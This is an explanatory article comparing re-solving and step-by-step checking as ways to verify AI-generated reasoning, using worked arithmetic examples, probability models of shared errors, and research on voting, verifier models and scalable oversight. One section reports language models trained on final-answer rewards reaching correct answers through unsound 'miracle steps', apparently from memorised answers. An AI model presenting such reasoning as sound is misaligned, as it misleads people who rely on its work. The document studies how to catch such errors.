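# Re-solving and step-by-step checking as ways to verify AI reasoning

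## Two ways to verify a solution

Verifying a solution means deciding whether to accept someone else's answer to a problem and the reasoning behind it. The *solver* is the person or model that produced the solution, and the *verifier* is the person, model or program that accepts or rejects it. A verifier can work in two ways. In *re-solving*, it works out its own answer to the problem and accepts the solution if the answers match. In *step checking*, it judges whether each inference in the solution follows from the problem and the earlier steps.

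Teachers have long recommended both methods. In *How to Solve It*, a handbook on mathematical problem solving, Polya (1957) told students to look back at a finished solution and ask whether they could check the argument and whether they could derive the result differently. Checking solutions has become pressing because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce them in bulk. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Three have since been retracted because of a single sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on computer-checked mathematics.

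### A solution with one faulty step

Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5 dollars. Ana buys 12 items, all of them pens or notebooks, and pays 44 dollars. How many notebooks does she buy? A solver hands in this:

1. Let n be the number of notebooks. Then Ana buys 12 − n pens.
2. The prices give 5n + 3(12 − n) = 44.
3. Multiplying out, 5n + 36 − n = 44.
4. So 4n = 8.
5. So n = 2, and Ana buys 2 notebooks.

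Step 3 is wrong. The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the line should read 5n + 36 − 3n = 44, which gives 2n = 8 and n = 4.

A re-solving verifier ignores the five steps, works the problem itself and gets 4. Since the solution's answer is 2, the verifier rejects it. The mismatch alone doesn't show which answer is wrong or where the solver made a mistake.

A step checker accepts steps 1 and 2 and stops at step 3. It can locate the error and identify its kind without finding out that the right answer is 4. Steps 4 and 5 follow from step 3, so they count as valid inferences from a false line. Ought's programming tutorial *Checking reasoning steps* uses this convention when it asks a language model whether a step is correct, assuming that the previous ones are. The prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instead asks for the earliest flawed step, because anything after it may depend on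 the error. A checker can also work backward. *AgentV-RL* (2026) pairs a verifier that works forward through a solution with one that starts at the conclusion and traces back to see whether the question and known facts justify it.

The answer a verifier compares against is the *reference answer*. A re-solver produces its own, but a reference answer can also come from outside, as when a teacher marks from an answer key. Comparing against a key is quick and needs no mathematical skill, but keys exist only for problems that somebody has already solved.

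An *answer test* checks the answer itself, without using the steps or a second solution, and takes less work than either method. For example, two notebooks and ten pens cost 10 + 30 = 40 dollars, but Ana paid 44, so the answer 2 cannot be right. *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad combinatorics problems, uses short programs as answer tests. Each program reads only the object that the solver has constructed and tests whether it meets the conditions of the problem. Many problems have no such test. When the answer is the number of ways something can happen, there is usually no way to substitute it back into the problem.

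Working systems often combine these checks. The verifier in *ODSA* (2026) receives a problem and a proposed answer without the working. It is instructed to assume the answer is wrong and test it by substituting it back and looking for counterexamples, then to re-solve the problem independently if the answer passes. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, the verifier checks whether the results that a claim depends on support it, then tries to derive the claim by another route or tests it on special cases. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "verifier" alone which kind of verification a system uses.

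### Two errors that cancel

Suppose the solver makes the same mistake in step 3, reaches 4n = 8, and then in step 5 subtracts 4 from 8 instead of dividing 8 by 4. It writes n = 4, which is the right answer, even though two of the five steps are wrong.

The re-solver also gets 4, so it accepts the solution. The answer test passes too, since four notebooks and eight pens do cost 44 dollars. Only the step checker finds the errors. They don't matter to someone who only wants to know how many notebooks to pack, but they do matter to someone who wants to rely on this solver for the next order. If Ana had paid 48 dollars, the same two errors would give 8 notebooks instead of the correct 6.

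Language models do produce such solutions. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators study right answers with unsound reasoning from a small model trained with rewards for final answers only. They sorted the flaws into six types. The most frequent, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out that x is zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like "cancelling" the 6s in 16/64 and correctly getting 1/4. In 21 cases, the right expression appeared after confused working, which they call a miracle step. To find out where these steps came from, the researchers made the model give answers with no working. The right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the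 other types of flaw. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers.

Larger models from 2025 had the same fault less often than the small model. OpenAI's GPT-5 used unsound reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and the company's smaller o4-mini did so in 12 of 25. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Mang and colleagues chose 32 test questions that the original small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning.

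### A sound solution and a mistaken verifier

Now suppose the solver does everything correctly and gets n = 4. The verifier re-solves the problem but miscalculates 3 × 12 as 34, so it gets 2n = 10 and n = 5. Because the answers differ, it rejects a correct solution, and nothing in its procedure would reveal its own error.

The result is worse when the verifier makes the same mistake as the solver. If both drop the factor of 3 in step 3, both get 2, so the answers match and the verifier accepts a wrong solution. A *shared error* is a mistake that the solver and verifier both make, so the verifier does not notice it.

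Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that verifiers rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems, which fits the first of these accounts. They used 15 language models as both solvers and verifiers, on problems from mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and gave the verifiers no reference answers. To explain the pattern, they counted how often verifiers had made a solving mistake of their own in the reasoning they wrote before a wrong rejection.

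A step checker can also reject sound work. It too has to confirm that 3 × 12 is 36 and may get that wrong, but it then objects to a particular line that someone else can check. Its doubts also accumulate over a long solution. Ought's tutorial runs its step checker on a word problem about sharing cookies, using a four-step solution in which every step is correct. The language model gave the steps probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83 of being right, which multiply to a probability of only 0.18 that the whole argument holds.

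### A misread question

In the last variant, the solver lets p be the number of pens, writes 3p + 5(12 − p) = 44, simplifies this to 60 − 2p = 44, then to 2p = 16, and concludes that Ana buys 8 pens. Every line is true and follows from what came before, but the question was about the number of notebooks.

A re-solver that reads the question properly gets 4 and rejects the solution. A step checker that checks only whether each line follows will accept all five lines. It catches the error only if it also compares the last line with the question. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) includes this extra check for puzzles in which a group has to cross a river under restrictions. The verifier accepts a sequence of positions if it begins at the given starting position, every move is allowed by the rules, and it ends at the goal. A sequence of legal moves that leaves the group on the wrong bank fails only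 the last condition.

Misreadings of this kind can outnumber successes. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research system Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Of the 200 answers clear enough to grade, 63 were mathematically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question asked, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*.

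The problem persists even when a computer checks the steps. Mathematicians write proofs in the programming language Lean so that a small trusted program, the kernel, can check every inference. Xena gives the example of a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no aⁿ + bⁿ equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of some other true statement that the author did not intend. About 290 of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

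For this reason, the people who verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 checked its steps and its final statement separately. Levent Alpöge had found the proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers with Anthropic's language model Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. They put the standard statement, which experts had already vetted, into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

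### Measuring how good a verifier is

A verifier can fail by rejecting correct solutions or by accepting incorrect ones, and researchers measure the two separately. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Suppose a verifier checks 80 correct and 20 incorrect solutions, accepting 72 of the correct ones and rejecting 12 of the incorrect ones. Its true positive rate is 72/80 = 90%, its true negative rate is 12/20 = 60%, and it judges 84 of the 100 solutions correctly. A verifier that accepts everything would judge 80 correctly, even though its true negative rate is zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the average of the two rates, which is 75% for the first verifier and 50% for the second.

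Both rates depend on what counts as a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, a common practice because a program can then do the marking. By that rule, Ana's solution, which gives four notebooks as the answer, is correct even when two errors in it cancelled out. A step checker that spots both errors and rejects the solution lowers its true positive rate, while a re-solver that misses them gets full credit. A low true positive rate on such a test can therefore mean that the verifier is inaccurate or that it is stricter than the marking.

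The *solve rate* is the share of attempts in which a given model or person gets a problem right. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from 64 attempts by each model at each problem. Because the solve rate doesn't depend on whether a model verifies anything, researchers can study how closely skill at verifying is related to skill at solving.

### What a verifier does and what a model is trained on

Re-solving and step checking are procedures for verifying a solution, whereas outcome and process supervision are kinds of feedback used to train a model. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final answer, and *process supervision* gives it on each reasoning step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) used this distinction to compare the two on competition-style mathematics problems. People often confuse the procedures with the kinds of supervision because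 comparing answers produces feedback about answers and checking steps produces feedback about steps. However, either procedure can be used with either kind of supervision.

Much verification involves no training. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used their verifiers to discard some of a solver's attempts, without changing the solver.

A developer can also get feedback about steps without anyone checking them. For example, the developer can take the faulty solution above as far as step 3, have a model finish it from there many times, and count how often the result matches the reference answer. Most continuations will arrive at 2, so step 3 gets a low score, although no one has looked at the multiplication. Conversely, AgentV-RL's forward verifier examines a solution step by step but gives a single yes or no on the whole, so a solver trained on that verdict would get no feedback about particular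 steps. The term *process reward model* refers to a model trained to score each step of a solution, whether or not it examines the inference to arrive at a score.

### Scalable oversight

The choice between re-solving and step checking matters most in *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not do or fully judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on using limited human oversight well in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. On such tasks, a re-solver has no correct answer of its own to compare with the AI's. No mathematician could have verified Alpöge's proof by first proving the Riemann hypothesis independently. A step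 checker judges one inference at a time, which may be possible even when judging the whole solution at once is not. Proposals to split a task that is hard to supervise into subtasks that are easier to evaluate rest on a similar hope. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses several of these proposals and finds it unclear whether they work for loosely defined research tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists process supervision among the existing lines of work in the field. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

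## What a matching answer proves, and when re-solving is enough

When a verifier can attempt a problem, how much a matching answer proves depends on three probabilities. The solver is right with probability p, the verifier is right with probability q, and if both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability c. Assume for now that the problem has only one correct answer and that the solver and verifier succeed or fail independently.

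A match can then come about in two ways. Both are right with probability pq. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and a fraction c of those cases produce the same wrong answer. The chance that a matching solution has the correct answer is therefore

P(correct given a match) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)c).

With p = 0.7, q = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the verifier agrees with 630 of the 700 correct solutions in a batch of 1,000. Of the 300 problems the solver got wrong, the verifier also gets 30 wrong, and on 3 of those it gives the same answer as the solver. So 630 of the 633 matching answers, or 99.5%, are correct. A mismatch is a good reason to look again, but 70 of the 367 solutions rejected this way, or 19%, are correct.

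The table compares this verifier with two weaker ones, keeping p at 0.7.

| Verifier | q | c | Correct after a match | Correct after a mismatch | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, few shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 90% | 99% |
| Weak, few shared errors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 85% | 67% | 20% | 92% |
| Weak, many shared errors | 0.2 | 0.6 | 49% | 78% | 20% | 52% |

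A verifier that solves only one problem in five can still provide useful evidence if its errors are scattered, because two wrong answers are then rarely the same. A match then raises confidence in a solution from 70% to 85%. But only 164 of the 1,000 solutions match, and discarding the rest would lose 560 correct ones. If wrong answers are instead the same 60% of the time, a match lowers confidence to 49%, and a mismatch raises it to 78%.

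A match is evidence of correctness only if correct solutions produce matches more often than incorrect ones do. This requires q, the verifier's solve rate, to exceed (1 − q)c, where c is the chance that the two answers match when both are wrong. The condition doesn't depend on the solver's ability, p. If c is 0.6, the verifier's solve rate must be above 37.5%. Even if wrong answers always matched, a rate above 50% would be enough.

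The same two quantities, q and c, determine a pure re-solver's error rates. It accepts a correct solution whenever it solves the problem, so its true positive rate is q. It accepts an incorrect one with probability (1 − q)c, so its true negative rate is 1 − (1 − q)c. The average of the two rates, which Zhou and colleagues report for their verifiers, is above 50% exactly when a match is evidence of correctness. A high true negative rate alone is weak evidence of skill; the weak verifier in the middle row, for example, rejects 92% of incorrect solutions mainly because it rejects nearly everything.

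### Whether errors are independent

Engineers faced this question long before language models could solve problems. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority output. The method depends on separate teams making different mistakes. Some supporters also proposed testing safety-critical software by automated re-solving, which meant running two versions and treating an output as correct whenever both versions produced it.

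Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

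The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on about 127. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They counted joint failures whether or not the wrong outputs were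 identical, so their result concerns the independence of failures, not the value of c. They also cautioned that it might not apply to other programs. More evidence may come. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, says that language models have made code cheap enough for people to try writing many versions again.

Variation in problem difficulty alone can make a solver's and a verifier's errors correlated. Suppose each gets 95% of easy problems and 45% of hard ones right, the test has equal numbers of both, and c is 0.5. Each solves 70% of the problems overall, so the formula with p = q = 0.7 gives a 92% chance that a matching answer is correct. The true chance is 88% overall, 99.9% on the easy problems and only 57% on the hard ones, where a user probably most needs a verifier.

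Language models also give the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On HELM, run by Stanford, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A value of 0.6 for c is therefore realistic, at least for multiple choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

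Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key, so the grading model was a pure re-solver. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the errors it shared with them. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. If models failed independently, a grader could overrate only models that get fewer than half the questions right, whatever the value of c. The graders overrated weaker models in general, which suggests that models also tend to fail on the same questions.

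One remedy is to pick a verifier unlike the solver. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, from sudoku to factual knowledge. For each pairing of solver and verifier, they calculated the *verifier gain*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's solve rate. For the verifiers in the table above, the gains would be about 30, 15 and −21 percentage points.

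Verification helped most when solver and verifier came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model verified its own solutions. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Stronger models were more useful for verifying other families' solutions but more likely to accept errors from their own family. Shared errors may be only part of the reason self-verification helped so little. Models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families already checked their work while solving, in 96% and 73% of their outputs, which left less for another pass to find. The study doesn't test pure re-solving, because the verifiers saw the proposed answer and could judge it by any method.

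Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

A second model can help check an answer without producing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, and measured how low a probability it assigned to the words of that answer. They scored this signal by the chance that it is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the signal scored 0.73 on average, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

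The second model didn't have to be larger. When Qwen-7B read the answers of OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family, the signal scored 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.50. But on open-ended trivia questions, a model's own uncertainty sometimes did better than either cross-model signal. Gorbett and Jana note that having the second model answer the question and comparing the answers gives an even better signal, but takes ten to a hundred times as much compute.

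### Voting as repeated re-solving

The simplest way to get a second solution is to run the same model again. In *majority voting*, also known as self-consistency, a model solves a problem many times and returns its most common answer, so each attempt is checked against the others. Drawing more samples keeps random slips from deciding the vote, but the result is still the answer the model is most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong.

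A model might get a certain problem right in 40% of its attempts. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a vote over many attempts will almost always return the right answer. If instead 45% of attempts give one wrong answer and 15% give another, the vote will almost always be wrong, even though a single attempt has a 40% chance of being right. The solve rate is the same in both cases, but the chance c that two wrong attempts give the same answer is about 0.17 in the first and 0.63 in the second.

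*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems they were given, which came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions with four options each. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that the share of problems where voting lowered accuracy was 57% and 66% for the two models tested, then measures c directly to look for the cause.

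Althoubi used Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing anything else, and drew eight answers to each problem. With reasoning on, two wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, c rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which most attempts failed fell by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 with reasoning on or off.

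The form of the answer also strongly affects c. For the same Qwen3 models, c was between 0.10 and 0.26 on AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, and between 0.61 and 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with only three wrong options per question.

Different models share fewer errors than repeated attempts by one model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from four companies solve each problem once without seeing each other's work. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 across families. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the panel's vote got 70% right with four solutions per problem, while a vote over 32 attempts by a single model got 43%.

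Unanimous answers were more reliable in mathematics than in science. All four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, unanimous answers were right 77% of the time. That figure rests on few cases, because the models were unanimous and wrong on about six of the 198 questions (3%). In those cases they had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use.

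No agreement threshold can catch an error that all the models share. If a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer with probability s, then M models are unanimously wrong with probability s^M times the chance that all of them err. Liu calls this probability the shared-error floor. Adding models lowers it, but only slowly when s is close to 1.

The panel also did well against four verifiers trained to score solutions, two of them process reward models. When choosing among 12 candidate solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the panel picked the right answer 96.6% of the time and the verifiers between 92.8% and 95.6%, although the verifiers read the full reasoning and the panel compared only answers. The panel's lead over the best verifier could be due to chance. So for picking out right answers to this sort of problem, re-solving by varied models can compete with scoring the steps.

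A panel can still do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Verification leaves less computing time for generating solutions to vote on. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed amount of computing is better used to generate more solutions or to verify fewer of them. Their verifier was a language model that checked a solution in writing before giving a verdict, although a model instructed to do this may re-solve the problem anyway. Verification had done better in comparisons that used the same number of solutions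 for both methods. But one verification took about twice as much text as one solution, so a solution with 32 verifications took about as much text as 65 solutions without any.

Once the researchers counted this computing, voting was better at most practical budgets. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on competition mathematics, verification needed eight times as much computing to match voting. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Verification could keep improving because it can pick out a correct answer that few attempts reached, but improving on the best voting result by 3.8% took 128 times the computing. Verification's advantage was greater on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the success rate of voting, using 256 times the computing.

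These ratios depend heavily on the verifier. A version of the model trained specifically to verify needed up to 16 times less computing than the same model with only a prompt. The reasoning model QwQ-32B needed four times as much computing as voting to match it, rather than eight. Better verifiers could therefore make verification more competitive with voting, but Singhi and colleagues found that even with a large budget, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of verifications per solution.

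### Right answers with unsound reasoning

The re-solver missed the two cancelling errors in Ana's solution because the answers matched. A correct guess from a few examples can pass in the same way. Someone might be asked for the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. They try a = b = 1, where the ratio (a + b)/√(ab) is 2, and a = 1 and b = 4, where it is 2.5, so they answer 2. That is correct, but two examples cannot rule out a pair with a smaller ratio. A re-solver also gets 2, whether by proving the result or by trying the same two examples.

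*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often right answers come with unsound reasoning. Its benchmark, IneqMath, turns olympiad-level proofs into questions with short answers. Each question requires either finding the best constant in an inequality or choosing which of six options describes the relation between two expressions. One automated judge compares the answer with the reference answer. Four more check the steps for generalising from a few examples, leaving out a justification, rounding where the argument needs exact values, and miscalculating. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five judges.

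On average, the models gave the right answer to 43.0% of the 200 test problems and a fully correct solution to 5.0%. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, the figures were 71.5% and 6.0%, and for OpenAI's o1 they were 62.5% and 8.0%. OpenAI's o3 had the most fully correct solutions, 21.0%, but only 37.0% right answers, so ranking the models by answers alone would have put it far below Grok 3 mini.

Most of the faults were gaps in the argument. On average, 85.0% of solutions left out a needed justification and 59.7% generalised from examples, while only 6.8% contained a miscalculation. Some of the incomplete arguments may be easy to repair. On solutions that people had labelled, three of the step judges were right 91% to 96% of the time and the arithmetic judge 71%. Because a solution must pass every judge, a single false alarm can fail a sound one. The share of sound solutions may therefore be somewhat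 higher than 5%, but not by enough to close a gap of 38 percentage points. The figures describe models from 2025 and should not be read as rates for current ones.

### When re-solving is enough

Re-solving is enough to verify a solution if the verifier can solve the problem well, the answer is short and unique, the solver and verifier rarely make the same errors, and nobody needs to know why the answer is correct.

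The more confidence a user needs from a match, the more able the verifier must be. If 70% of solutions are correct and the user wants 99% confidence after a match, the verifier needs a solve rate of about 81% when c is 0.1 and about 96% when c is 0.6. A developer can estimate the solve rate and c by giving the solver and verifier problems with known answers. The test problems have to be as hard as those the system will face, since a solve rate from easier ones would make a match look more convincing than it is.

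Uniqueness matters because re-solving can reject a correct answer when a problem has more than one. Asked for two primes that add up to 100, a solver might answer 3 and 97 and a verifier 47 and 53. Six pairs are correct, so an answer test, which adds the numbers and checks that they are prime, is far better than comparing answers. Programs have the same problem because two correct ones rarely have identical code. Liu therefore counted programs as matching if they produced the same outputs on a set of shared inputs. When all the models' programs matched, 95% passed further tests, compared with 53% when the panel was split.

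A short answer also needs enough possible values for a match to be useful evidence. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so c is 1, and a verifier who tosses a coin provides no evidence. When a numerical answer has a thousand possible values, wrong answers can differ from each other in far more ways.

Someone packing Ana's notebooks needs only the right number, but for a theorem we need the reasons it is true. If a verifier were asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and said yes, that answer would match Alpöge's result but would be no evidence that the proof is valid.

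Auditors of US companies can choose between similar methods when they check estimates in company accounts, such as how much of the money customers owe will never be paid. *AS 2501*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors, allows three approaches, alone or in combination. Auditors can test the methods, data and assumptions behind the company's estimate, which resembles step checking. They can develop an independent expectation and compare it with the company's figure, which resembles re-solving. Or they can look at later events, such as how much the customers did pay, which supplies something like an outside reference answer.

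To guard against shared errors, the standard requires auditors to test any of the company's own data, assumptions or methods that they use to form an expectation. Otherwise, a faulty sales record could distort the auditor's figure and the company's in the same way and make them agree. Auditors who re-solve with the company's inputs must therefore also check part of its process.

Estimates also lack the single exact answer that the formula assumes. An auditor's expectation may be a range, and the wider it is, the more wrong figures will fall inside it. *AS 2501* therefore requires that the range contain only reasonable outcomes and that sufficient evidence support it. In *Audit Focus*, its guidance on auditing estimates, the PCAOB warns that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. An expectation formed this way is more likely to match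 the company's estimate, whether or not the estimate is sound.

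## What a step-by-step check proves

A step-by-step check can in principle prove that a solution is correct, while a matching answer can only make this more likely. A step is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever the problem's conditions and the earlier lines it relies on are true. If every step is valid and the last one gives what the question asked for, the solution is correct.

If every step is valid, the conclusion is true. The first step follows from the problem's conditions, so it is true. The second follows from those conditions and the first step, so it is also true, and the same goes for every later step. The verifier only has to judge the steps, so it doesn't need to know the answer or be able to find the steps itself.

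An invalid step shows that the argument fails, but the answer may still be right. Ana's solver, for example, reached the right answer because its two errors cancelled.

The condition on the last step is easy to overlook. Suppose the problem is to solve √(x + 2) = x. Squaring both sides gives x + 2 = x², so x is 2 or −1. Both steps are valid, since any number that satisfies the original equation must be 2 or −1. But −1 does not satisfy it, because √(−1 + 2) is 1. A checker has to notice that the steps only rule out other solutions and don't prove that both 2 and −1 are solutions.

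### What a checker needs for each step

To judge a step, a checker needs the problem, the earlier results that the step relies on, and the definitions and assumptions that apply to it. In Ana's solution, step 4 relies only on step 3. Step 2 relies on the prices in the problem and on step 1, which defines n as the number of notebooks. Without that definition, a checker couldn't tell whether the 5 should multiply n or 12 − n.

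Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define a step's *premises* as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. They had language models identify each step's premises and then judge the step's logic from those alone. The models were 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors this way than when they read the whole solution up to that step. The method depends on finding all the premises, because a checker may reject a valid step if one is missing. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in grade-school problems and 90% in competition problems.

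Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, translated solutions into a formal language and found that almost every conclusion rested on at most four earlier statements. If that limit holds throughout a 100-statement solution, a checker that reads only the premises of each statement reads at most 400 statements in total, while one that rereads everything up to and including each statement reads 5,050.

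A record of premises also shows how far an error spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues call a valid step with a false premise an *accumulation error*. Steps 4 and 5 of Ana's faulty solution are examples. When repairing the solution, the solver can keep the lines that don't depend on the mistake.

### How large a step should be

The solver could have written Ana's solution in one step: "The prices give n = 4." To judge that step, a checker would have to re-solve the problem. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but there are more of them, and the checker could make a mistake on each.

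A checker can also vary the step size as it goes. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model check a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any check found a flaw. The early rounds remove proofs with obvious errors with little compute, so only the remaining ones need close reading.

One test of step-by-step checking used the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote proofs and revised them after each check. The proofs scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 when the model checked each whole proof 12 times, and 22 when it checked smaller and smaller parts. Checking smaller parts also used a quarter less text than the repeated whole-proof checks. With only six problems, the five-point difference between the two methods could be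 due to chance.

### How errors add up over a long solution

A step checker can raise a false alarm on a valid step or miss an invalid one. Let f be the chance of a false alarm on any valid step, and assume that false alarms on different steps are independent. A sound solution with n steps then passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
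| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A checker that accepts 99% of valid steps therefore rejects most sound 100-step solutions. The table also shows when smaller steps help. If a solver splits each of 100 steps into ten, and the false-alarm rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, a sound solution still passes only 37% of the time. The rate has to fall by more than a factor of ten for the split to help. In its tutorial, Ought asks how anyone could be confident in a long argument if each extra step lowers the probability that the whole is right. That requires the error rate per check to fall faster than the number of steps grows.

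Misses don't accumulate in the same way. The checker accepts a solution with one bad step only if it misses that step, however many valid steps surround it. The chance of this is about the checker's miss rate, m, or slightly lower because the checker may reject the solution over a false alarm on another step. To accept a solution with several bad steps, the checker has to miss all of them.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 solutions are sound, the other 300 have one bad step each, every solution has 100 steps, and m is 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the checker accepts 633 sound solutions and 27 faulty ones, so 96% of the accepted solutions are sound. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it accepts only 256 sound solutions and 11 faulty ones, but 96% of those are still sound. The higher false-alarm rate hardly changes how much a pass proves, but it makes a rejection weaker evidence of an error,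 because the share of rejected solutions that are sound rises from 20% to 61%.

A second reviewer can reduce false alarms by checking only the disputed line. If the reviewer overturns nine out of ten false alarms, the false-alarm rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a sound 100-step solution passes 90% of the time instead of 37%. But the reviewer may also dismiss some real errors.

### Checking the same proof five times

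*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that repeats its checks to miss fewer errors. A language model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model then checks the proof step by step, using a different prompt that tells it to act as a verifier and not to correct errors or fill gaps.

The verifier sorts its objections into two kinds. A *critical error* is a false statement or an invalid inference, and the verifier does not check the lines that depend on it. A *justification gap* is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete, so the verifier assumes the conclusion and continues. An optional review removes mistaken objections. The solver then revises the proof and submits it again. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks in a row.

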